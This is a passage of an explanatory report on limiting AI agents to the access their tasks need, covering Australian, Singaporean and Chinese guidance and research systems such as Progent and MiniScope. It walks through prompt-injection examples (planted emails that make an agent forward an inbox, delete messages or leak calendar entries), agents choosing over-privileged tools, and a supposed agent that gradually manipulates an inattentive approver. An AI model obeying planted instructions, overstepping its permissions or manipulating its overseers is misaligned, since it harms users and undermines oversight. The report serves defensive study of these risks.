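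These controls are not law. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026), an organisation has to comply with the ISM only if legislation or a lawful direction compels it. This applies to private operators of critical infrastructure too. The directorate encourages organisations to learn about Australia's critical infrastructure law, but doesn't claim that the law makes the new agent controls binding.

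Federal agencies are under more pressure. They are subject to the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), which prescribes what government entities must do, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Annual Release* (2026). The law firm Mallesons' article *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* places the directorate's technical manuals beneath the PSPF's requirements, as part of its technical backbone. Each ISM control isn't necessarily compulsory, however, because under the ISM every organisation selects and tailors controls to its own risks.

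The ISM does provide for a decision before any harm occurs. An authorising officer reviews a system's security risks and may refuse to let it operate, limit its functions or later revoke permission. The officer could deny the procurement agent access to the contract files until someone explained why it needed them. For most systems, though, this officer is the organisation's own chief information security officer, and the assessor may also be on its staff. The decision goes to the head of the Australian Signals Directorate or a delegate only for top secret systems.

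Federal agencies also have the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, which extends the government's technical standard for AI. Agencies "must" work out which agentic behaviour their goals require and authorise agents to access only the information and tools they need. But they only "should" list each agent's necessary tools and limit it to those, which makes it unclear how firm the duty is. Agencies should also consider when to use smaller, specialised models, on the grounds that larger ones usually add delay and overhead, so this is a rule about performance more than safety. The Digital Transformation Agency describes the addendum as best-practice guidance, so "must" may carry less force than it would in a regulation.

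Even established requirements don't guarantee compliance. According to GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed*, 79% of entities reported effective compliance with the PSPF on technology security.

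## Singapore's framework for AI agents and the grading of autonomy

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks but say little about how to identify them, and Singapore gives deployers more help. Its Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched a voluntary framework on 22 January 2026 for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed the framework. On 20 May it published version 1.5, which incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

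### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. In one of IMDA's illustrations, a software engineering agent has a lot of autonomy but a small action-space, because it can read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change files or reach external systems. Another agent has a large action-space because it can browse the web and modify files, but it has little autonomy because a human approves each step or it follows a fixed procedure.

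The first agent can't delete anything even if nobody is watching it, but if the second agent's approver stops paying attention, little else may prevent a harmful change.

The action-space of some agents is hard to limit. A computer-use agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, so it can do nearly anything a person could do at that computer. Its list of tools has only one entry, from which a checker can learn almost nothing about what the agent can do. The deployer has to limit the accounts it logs in to and the sites it can reach.

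### Judging whether a task suits an agent

IMDA asks deployers to weigh an agent's benefits against its risk, which depends on how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Five factors affect the severity:

- how much error the work tolerates
- whether the agent can reach sensitive data
- whether it can reach external systems
- how much it can change
- how easily someone can reverse those changes

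The likelihood of harm depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, the agent's exposure to external systems, and whether an outside party supplies or runs the agent. Exposure to external systems raises the likelihood because an agent can leak data to them and pick up instructions planted in them.

The retailer's complaints agent reads messages written by strangers, so attempts at prompt injection are fairly likely however much access it has. Letting it read every order instead of one hardly changes that likelihood but greatly increases the possible damage.

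IMDA gives no weights or cut-off for the factors, so two retailers could assess the same agent and reach opposite decisions. Because the deployer controls several of the factors, a poor result may be a reason to narrow the agent's access instead of dropping the project. IMDA tells organisations to set limits and then decide whether they can accept the remaining risk.

IMDA says some tasks "may be better served by deterministic workflows", meaning software that follows fixed steps, but it doesn't say which tasks. When an organisation does use an agent, IMDA suggests making it follow a standard operating procedure instead of planning every step itself. This is close to what OWASP calls least agency.

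### Limits in code and limits in prompts

IMDA recommends least-privilege policies for an agent's tools and data. For example, a coding assistant with up-to-date software documentation may not need a general web search. Permissions should normally expire after a set time or session, and users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

IMDA prefers to enforce such limits through access controls rather than prompts, which an agent may ignore. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define by fixed rules, such as harmful content, which another model may filter better.

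A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, applies this approach strictly. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent can access and the maximum amount it can transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in isolated hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes. According to the case study, the agent therefore has no sensitive data that a planted instruction could extract.

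In another of IMDA's cases, Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, tested computer-use agents on tasks such as applying for social assistance. The agents often included personal details that the application didn't need. In their recorded reasoning, they sometimes treated those details as relevant or assumed that they had to pass on everything they had. IMDA suggests that this finding could lead to more specific prompts. Its own general preference, though, implies that withholding the unneeded details from the agent would be better, at least when someone can work out in advance what the form requires.

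IMDA's case studies don't all follow least privilege. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents in a system designed to have as much information as possible. The system can then, for example, warn engineers planning an upgrade about a marketing campaign. Such coordination may be a good reason for broad internal access, but the design conflicts with limiting access to the minimum needed. IMDA presents the company as an example of stricter controls on a public-facing agent.

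### How Dayos grades its IT tickets

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. The company first scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
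|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out if the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Accounting code updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

No engineer is involved in tier 1, but a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's actions biweekly. Dayos considers this enough because every tier 1 action is reversible. That seems too optimistic for password resets. If an attacker poses as an employee and asks for a reset, the attacker is also the one who confirms the agent's proposal. Dayos can reset the password again, but it can't take back whatever the attacker read in the meantime. It is also unclear how an access request in tier 1 differs from a permission change in tier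 3.

The tiers set the agent's autonomy, but IMDA doesn't say in its account whether they also set its access. If the agent's login can change security settings, its own reading of the ticket may be all that keeps it out of tier 3, and an attacker could write a ticket that looks routine. Removing those permissions from the login would make the boundary much firmer.

Dayos reported these results itself. It says the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates for any tier. This also wasn't a controlled test, so it can't show that the tiers made the agent safer. The 60% is the share of tickets Dayos was willing to automate, which is different from the share an agent can safely handle.

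### Five levels of autonomy

IMDA adapted its grades of human involvement from Feng and colleagues, who define five levels by the user's role. They illustrate them with a user who asks for research on how generative AI has affected the US economy:

1. As an operator, the user plans and leads the research. The agent helps on request, for example by summarising a report.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
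3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and does the research. The user can ask for changes but may be unable to take over.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

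IMDA uses four of these roles and leaves out the consultant. It also considers an agent's instructions when judging its autonomy, whereas the five levels don't depend on them. An agent that follows a fixed procedure with nobody approving its steps would be at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but under IMDA's framework its instructions limit its autonomy.

The levels measure how involved the user is, but not whether the user can judge the work. Dayos's first two tiers could get much the same grade because in both someone confirms what the agent proposes, even though that person is a qualified engineer only in tier 2.

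*Defining AI Agents* explains that other scales grade autonomy by how well the agent performs or by the agent's own role, so a contract or regulation that capped an agent at "level 3" would have to name the scale.

### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent acts at a given level and no higher. The issuer would check this with private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new setting.

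Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". Suppose the pass mark is 90% of a set of tasks. A tester first runs the agent without help, and if it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, the tester adds the kind of help an approver gives, then the kind a consultant gives, and so on. The agent's level is determined by the least help it needs to reach 90%.

This risks mistaking incompetence for restraint. An agent may fail when working alone because it stops to ask for approval, or because it is bad at the task. A clumsy agent that deletes files without asking might get a low level because it needs a lot of help to reach 90%. The tester's records of when the agent asked for help could show why it needed help, but an issuer would also need to test directly whether the agent goes ahead when it should stop.

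*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a different kind of certification, in which more autonomous agents are tested in more scenarios and must score higher to pass. To comply, an agent must also take only actions on its permitted list.

A regulator or customer could check either certificate, but neither would show that a task needs the certified level of autonomy. A complaints agent could hold a valid level 4 certificate while doing a job that needs only level 2.

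### The limits of human approval

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out the highest level of autonomy. They argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people increase as users give up more control to an agent, and that safety risks are especially worrying because they can affect human life. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but think it might be justified when the material is so complex that a user's input would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world.

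A common objection to keeping humans in control is that they can't approve everything. IMDA says that continuous oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale and can cause alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable. This is plausible, but IMDA gives no measurements of how quickly attention declines.

The objection is a good argument against approving every step, but it is weak against Mitchell and colleagues, because a person can keep control of an agent without approving each action. An approver who accepts every request is a harder case, because the agent is then nominally at level 4 but close to level 5 in practice. Feng and colleagues add that an agent with goals contrary to its user's could exploit this by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

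IMDA advises organisations to reserve human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and to keep approval requests short. They should also track how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long reviewers take. A low rejection rate could mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is usually right. An organisation could find out which by occasionally slipping in a request that the reviewer should reject.

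Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, limits how often it asks the user for approval. By default, it can read files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Permanent approvals interrupt the user less, but they accumulate, and a later task may not need them. CodeBuddy asks again when a command looks suspicious, but this depends on software recognizing such commands.

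### Whom the framework binds

Singapore's framework is not binding. MDDI describes it as guidance and as part of an approach that leaves space for innovation. EU law, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

A deployer that follows the framework has to assess risk, set limits and decide that the remaining risk is tolerable. This is different from justifying each permission as necessary, and IMDA doesn't require a written case for either. The deployer also checks its own compliance. IMDA recommends a central record of agents and their permissions, logs that no one can delete, and regular audits of human approval. An outside auditor could use all of these, but the framework doesn't provide for one.

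Ignoring the framework carries no penalty. IMDA says organisations remain accountable for their agents, but any legal consequence would have to come from a contract or another law. Contracts are the more direct route, as with OWASP's list. IMDA advises deployers to clarify each party's obligations and to ask vendors for narrowly scoped access keys and logs of tool calls.

### China's move towards binding rules

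China has moved further towards binding rules on agents, but the main ones are still unfinished. On 8 May 2026, its cyberspace regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines say users should keep final decision-making authority, as The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. They also call on developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents.

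Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* calls the Chinese guidelines policy guidance and reports that the government still plans specific rules for agents. The guidelines' wording on standards is also tentative. In a translation edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the authorities "support the formulation of mandatory standards" in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and encourage companies to follow relevant standards. Some reports make the guidelines sound more like finished law. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes mandatory standards, government filings and product recalls for high-risk sectors such as healthcare, with self-regulation for low-risk ones.

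China has had binding rules for human-like AI services, such as companions, since July. They require security assessments and algorithm filings, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. An agent that approves purchases or resolves IT tickets would probably fall outside these rules.

China's other texts on AI safety also address excess access. In September the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes as a set of principles. It covers the risk of agents with excessive permissions, according to the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az in *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ*. On 4 November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a self-regulatory pact, as Lianhe Zaobao reported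 in *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). The pact calls for monitoring and automatic cut-offs to stop agents from exceeding their authority. These measures would help enforce access limits, but an agent given far too much access could still do harm without exceeding its authority.

China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to The Standard. This is the most likely source of a binding limit, but it is not yet clear whether it will limit agents to the access their tasks need.

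## Working out the permissions a task needs

OWASP, the Five Eyes agencies and Singapore tell deployers to limit an agent to the access its task needs, but leave deployers to work out what access that is. Since 2025, researchers have built systems that try to compute the access each task needs. These systems can remove a lot of unneeded access, but they depend on a good description of the task and on the permissions that service providers offer.

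### Why fixed roles fit agents badly

Microsoft (2026) recommends role-based access for agents, which gives them more access than a task needs, like the accountant with a year's worth of access. Noyan reports in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that during every task, a company's agent typically holds all the tools its role might need.

A role is an especially poor fit for an agent because the agent's steps depend on what it reads as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". At first, the only clear step is to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the messaging service Slack, so the agent now needs to read the inbox and post a message. Next week's list may require different tools. Even for the same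 list, a small change in wording can lead a language model to take different steps.

A role broad enough to cover any to-do list would probably include permission to send email. In the example, one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and an agent with that role could carry it out.

### Moving one meeting

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counts 37 methods in Google Calendar, which are operations that other software can request. Users grant access to these methods through 17 scopes, each covering a set of them. ChatGPT's calendar connector advertised only reading, but it requested scopes covering 12 methods, including some that change or delete events. Scopes covering five methods would have been enough for what it advertised.

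An integration that does edit events might request the same 12 methods. To move the meeting, the agent needs only two of them, one to find the event and one to change its time, which leaves 10 the task doesn't need.

That count is a crude measure of risk. A method that deletes events is riskier than one that reads them, but each adds one to the gap. The count also adds nothing for the two methods the agent uses, even though the agent can use them on every event in the calendar. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that an OAuth scope covers a type of operation, such as editing events, and can't specify the exact operation a task implies, such as moving this meeting to Wednesday. A narrower scope can therefore close only part of the gap.

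### How much unneeded access agents hold

Zhu and colleagues made the same comparison for other connectors. For each connector, the table shows the number of methods covered by the permissions it requested and the number covered by the smallest permissions that would have supported its functions.

| Service | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, needed | Claude, requested | Claude, needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
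| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

Six of the nine connectors requested more permissions than they needed. The figures date from late 2025, so the vendors may have changed the permissions since. The figures also understate the surplus for any one request, because everything a connector can do counts as needed. Claude's calendar connector has no surplus in the table, but a user who only asks when the next meeting starts needs very few of its 15 methods.

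Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official MCP server offers over 90 tools, including ones that delete files and logs. Most programs that host agents give users no easy way to pick a safe subset. Nearly all also automatically enable any new tools a server adds, so an agent can gain a delete function after the deployer has reviewed its access.

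Larger surveys measure what applications can do more than whether they have access they don't need. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. Some of this access is necessary, since a web search tool, for example, has to use the network.

*SkillScope* (2026) comes closer to measuring excess. It examined 68,312 skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do, and found 6,590 that took actions beyond the user's task. The paper calls such violations prevalent, though it found them in about one skill in ten.

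A short tool list isn't enough to limit an agent to the access its task needs, either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they limit which tools an agent has but don't check by default whether each call is authorised.

### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

Surplus access would matter less if agents reliably avoided using it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, ran the 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents often chose an over-privileged tool. Each simulated scenario offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools. Two language models and human reviewers checked that any of the six could do the task alone. The researchers also made low-privilege tools fail with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. They counted an agent as over-privileged if it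 used a high-privilege tool within five turns while an adequate low-privilege tool remained untried.

The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The two worst performers were small models, which complicates efforts to limit capability and access together.

GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 35 it switched to one after two low-privilege tools had failed. Switching after failures is more forgivable, and a person might do the same, but it is still a problem for deployers because connections often fail and an attacker may be able to make them fail. Once tools began failing, telling the models to prefer low privileges had only a limited effect. Training them to do so worked much better.

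### Progent

Progent places a checker between an agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which specifies a tool and the arguments the agent may or may not give it. Ordinary code compares every call with these rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. For Alice's to-do list, that policy allows only a search for an email from Alice with that subject line. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the two. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy, Progent applies the change automatically only when

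A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval.

In the example, the agent finds Alice's list and needs access to the inbox and Slack. Granting this access would expand the agent's permissions, so someone has to approve it. The agent then learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and Progent automatically narrows the Slack rule to messages to that name. Later, the agent reads the planted instruction to forward the inbox. If that instruction leads the language model to propose a rule that allows `send_email`, the solver flags another expansion and the approver can refuse it.

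Progent guarantees that an agent can't gain permissions without approval, but it doesn't guarantee that the first policy is minimal, because a language model wrote it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output may cause an update to loosen the limits. The approval step addresses this risk only if the approver can recognise a hostile request, which may be hard because Alice's list and the planted instruction are both emails that lead the agent to ask for more access.

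Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The researchers report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. Every expansion was approved automatically in these tests, so the gains don't depend on a careful user.

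On AgentDojo, the first policy reduced the attack success rate to 2.5% with updates switched off. Human review reduced it to zero, assuming the reviewer would never allow unrestricted payments or add an attacker's address. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which may limit approval fatigue.

The AgentDojo results are less informative about limits on reading. The researchers let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools whatever the task, so the test mostly measured limits on harmful actions. They also excluded two attacks that Progent isn't designed to stop, both of which steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel.

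The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the absolute reduction is smaller for models that are more resistant to attacks.

### MiniScope

MiniScope chooses permissions without a language model. The agent submits a plan listing its proposed calls. MiniScope uses the service's public documentation to work out which methods each permission scope covers, then picks the scopes with the lowest total weight that together allow every call in the plan. By default, a scope's weight is the number of methods it covers.

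The user sees the requested scopes and can refuse them or allow them once, for the session or always. MiniScope checks each call against what the user granted. It holds the user's real credentials, so the agent can't use them to get around the check. If the plan changes midway, MiniScope keeps the scopes already granted, computes the smallest set of scopes to add and prompts the user again.

For example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains a line telling the agent to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then asks the user for permission to send and delete messages. This may reveal the attack, but the user has to notice the word "delete", because they would expect a request for permission to send.

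Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had invented for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. They also asked other language models to choose the scopes, using MiniScope's own answers as the standard. Proprietary models matched those answers 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. This comparison couldn't show a model doing better than MiniScope, but it does suggest that asking a language model to "apply least privilege" is unreliable.

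MiniScope added 1–6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on their habits. The researchers didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stopped or how many tasks agents completed with and without it, so their results don't allow a direct comparison with Progent.

A user who tires of these prompts may choose "always allow". This has the same drawback as CodeBuddy's permanent approvals, because the system keeps its permission to edit events after it has moved the meeting. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over a permission's whole life.

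### Setting a ceiling or removing tools

One way to stop planted text from widening an agent's permissions is to set the permissions before the agent reads any such text. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), turns a prediction of what the task will need into a ceiling on authority for the whole task, before any repository text or tool output is available. An agent that delegates part of the work proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get, within that ceiling.

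This seems well suited to a request such as "fix the failing test in this folder". It would work poorly for Alice's to-do list, because the list itself determines which tools the agent needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues more generally that an estimate of a task's needs can be too narrow or too broad.

*PRISM* (2026) determines what a task needs by removing tools from an agent and observing whether it can still finish. It defines a tool's necessity as the change in the probability of success when that tool is removed. An agent with 20 tools has over a million possible combinations, so PRISM tests a sample of them and trains a model to estimate the results for the rest.

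The experiment is useful for enforcement because an auditor could repeat it without trusting the deployer's explanation. But it yields a probability of success, and someone still has to decide how much a permission must raise that probability to be justified. If an agent completes 94% of tasks without access to all customer orders and 96% with it, a retailer and a privacy regulator may well disagree about whether it needs that access.

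Once someone has set the right limits, enforcing them seems to work. In a controlled test, *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad credentials with three kinds of limited ones after agents had read hostile text. With broad credentials, 1,649 out-of-scope requests went through, against none with the limited ones. But the researchers supplied the limits, so the test provides little evidence about how to find them. In a further test on AgentDojo, agents completed few of their tasks.

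A low rate of successful attacks doesn't prove that permissions are tight, since an agent may hold access that no attacker in the test tried to use. *Ajar* (2026) therefore measured the share of unneeded calls that each of five defences let through, weighted by the harm those calls could do. Two defences scored nearly the same on this measure, but the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed differed by 37 percentage points between them. A buyer comparing such products should ask for all three figures, covering attacks, access and task completion.

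### A task may have several minimums

Even with a fixed plan, the smallest set of permissions may not be unique. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) counts one grant as smaller than another only if it allows some, but not all, of the other's operations and no additional ones. A grant is minimal if it is enough for the task and no smaller grant is. Xu applied this test to the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft 365 data, had more than one minimal grant, compared with 3.2% on Google. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so real workloads may give different rates.

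For example, an agent that only needs to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, has two minimal choices:

- The `bigquery` scope covers 286 methods in 10 services, and 144 of them can change something.
- The `cloud-platform.read-only` scope covers 565 methods in 27 services, of which Xu counts 61 as able to change something.

An attacker could see less with the first and alter less with the second. Using its default cost calculation, MiniScope would select the first because it covers fewer methods, even though the task only involves reading. Users can change this calculation, but they first have to decide which risk worries them more.

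Two minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in size. An agent can manage projects in Firebase, Google's app development platform, with a grant that covers 248 operations or one that covers 12,247. Both are minimal because each allows something the other doesn't.

Xu also asked six frontier models to choose among grants that were sufficient for Microsoft Graph tasks. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. They did much better than the agents in Yang and colleagues' test, but they were choosing from a list and had been told to grant as little extra authority as possible. In 22.1% of decisions, they still picked a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's risk measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services reached and access to administrative functions.

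Several different grants would therefore sometimes satisfy a legal duty to grant "the minimum". An auditor can show that a grant is excessive by finding a smaller one that is still enough for the task. But the auditor would need a rule about which risks count most to object to the 12,247-operation grant. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which would at least leave someone accountable for the choice. Service providers could often remove the dilemma by offering a narrower permission.

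All of this assumes that someone has turned the task into a list of operations. Xu cites a 2003 paper in which Schneider argues that the minimum set of permissions isn't computable in general. This seems right for an open-ended request such as Alice's to-do list.

### Harm through permissions the task needs

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task requires, such as one that gets a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product over other valid options. Progent also doesn't cover attacks on an agent's written answers, such as planted text that makes a summary false.

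The calendar agent has the same weakness. Even if a perfect check leaves it only the methods for finding and changing events, it can still move the wrong meeting. If the user named the meeting and the day, a rule on the method's arguments could prevent this. If the user said "find a time that suits everyone", the agent has to choose the day itself, and a line planted in someone's invitation could influence that choice.

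The agent could also leak data with these two methods. A hidden instruction could make it read the user's other appointments and copy them into the description of the meeting it is moving, where guests from outside the company can see them. Noyan proposes banning dangerous combinations of permissions, but this task needs both reading and editing. To catch the leak, someone would have to inspect the new description before the guests receive it.

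## Choosing the least capable model that suffices

Even with access only to what its task needs, the calendar agent could move the wrong meeting or copy private appointments into an invitation. How often it does so depends partly on the model it runs on. Several proposals would limit the model's capability as well as the agent's access, so that developers and deployers use the least capable model that does the task to the required standard. The reasons for this include cost, energy use and the risk of catastrophe, and these can favour different models.

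### The rule of least power

In February 2006 an advisory group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, approved *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), a short document that recommends using the least powerful computer language that suits the purpose. In its example, if someone publishes weather data in a simple structured format, other people can put it in a table, average it or plot it. A Java applet (a small program that runs in a web page) may display the data more slickly, but a search engine can't detect that the page is about weather, and people can usually find out what the applet does only by running it.

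The more a language can compute, the less anyone can learn about a program written in it by reading the code. The most powerful languages are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation a computer can do. People typically can't determine what an arbitrary program in such a language will do without running it, and often can't tell whether it will ever produce useful output. Less powerful languages are also usually easier to secure. For example, a bug-free processor for regular expressions (patterns for matching text) avoids many of the security flaws that a general language like C++ allows.

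Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn warn against choosing too weak a language, because clumsy workarounds for its limits add their own complexity. Their rule was also modest in scope. Mendelsohn (2012) quotes Kevin Braun, a W3C mailing list member, who thought the document was about reusing information on the web and not a broad principle of design. Tennison (2011) explains that the advisory group's findings are not binding.

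The W3C's argument applies much better to replacing an agent with a program that follows fixed steps than to replacing a large language model with a small one. OWASP's least agency implies the first kind of replacement when a task doesn't need an agent. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) is no more readable than a larger one, since someone still has to run it to see what it does.

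### Small models for agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Nvidia researchers, argues that small models can do much of the work inside agents. It defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 this definition covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Developers usually write long prompts that confine an agent's model to a few narrow jobs, such as picking a tool or summarising one type of document, even if the agent looks like a general assistant. The paper argues that a small model can do such a job well enough after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the job. Running a 7-billion-parameter model also takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the small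 model takes a few hours on specialised chips, so a developer can fix a fault overnight.

The paper's reasons are mostly about cost and convenience, but two also matter for safety. An agent's code expects tool calls in an exact format, and a general model that can produce many formats occasionally uses the wrong one. A developer can train a small model to use only one format, which makes the agent more predictable, although a correctly formatted call can still refund the wrong order. A deployer that runs a small model on its own hardware also has more control over its data.

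A common objection is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. The paper replies that developers can fine-tune small models for the task and afford to let them reason for longer, and that agents break problems into steps so simple that deeper understanding adds little. The last argument is the least convincing, because errors compound across steps. If a task has 10 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. A person or system also has to break the task down well, and the paper suggests that a large model could direct the work while small ones do parts of it.

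To convert an existing agent, the paper proposes that the developer record the calls the agent makes to its model, except those that talk to the user. The developer then removes sensitive data, groups the calls into recurring jobs and fine-tunes a small model for each. This takes roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The retailer from earlier would have to store records from many customer complaints, so it would hold more data in order to use a less capable model. The paper recommends encryption, access controls and anonymisation, which would reduce this problem.

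*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* predicts that developers will shift to small models if they follow their natural priorities, but it explicitly makes no recommendation. It also concedes that large models might remain cheaper in practice, because a provider serving many customers can keep its machines busier than a company running its own specialised model.

### Frugal AI in France

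The French proposal would limit AI for environmental reasons. AFNOR's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), an English summary from France's standards body, describes frugality as reducing the overall need for energy and materials, including by redefining what users require. A working group of over a hundred members produced the full text, *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*. Ecolab, the environment ministry's innovation laboratory, launched the project.

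AFNOR distinguishes efficiency, which means achieving a fixed result with fewer resources, from frugality, which means accepting a result that is good enough. A provider can call a service frugal only if it has shown that the service needs AI and that a solution using fewer resources wouldn't meet the same goal. The provider must also have questioned the need itself and adopted good practices for reducing the service's impact.

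One of those practices stops deployers from getting around a "least capable" rule by setting a standard high enough to justify almost any model. AFNOR says that a project shouldn't set an accuracy target unless it can explain why a lower figure would be unacceptable. If staff will correct the remaining errors by hand, the project should also ask why manual work couldn't be the normal method. For example, if the retailer wants its agent to handle 95% of complaints correctly and leave the rest to a clerk, it would have to explain why handling 90% and leaving more to the clerk would be unacceptable.

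Developers should start with the simplest option, symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, and move to more energy-intensive options only if it isn't enough. They should try ordinary machine learning before deep learning, the family of techniques behind language models. They can also use a light model for obvious cases and a heavier one for the rest.

AFNOR says its text is neither law nor a French standard, and it refers readers elsewhere for security. The working group had no measurements to rank the practices by, so its members voted. They ranked considering alternatives to AI third for environmental benefit and first for popularity. The vote is decent evidence of what practitioners think is worthwhile, but not of how much energy the practice saves.

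Customers and civil society can use the framework to check a provider's claims. For instance, a provider that has compared only a few options can't call its service the most frugal possible. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Engagement Kit for Frugal AI* lists voluntary practices that organisations can cite in their own charters. Like the framework, it puts questioning the need for AI first. According to Ecolab's *Digital ecological footprint*, a European standards committee has also begun work on measuring AI's environmental impact.

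### Liability for combining three properties

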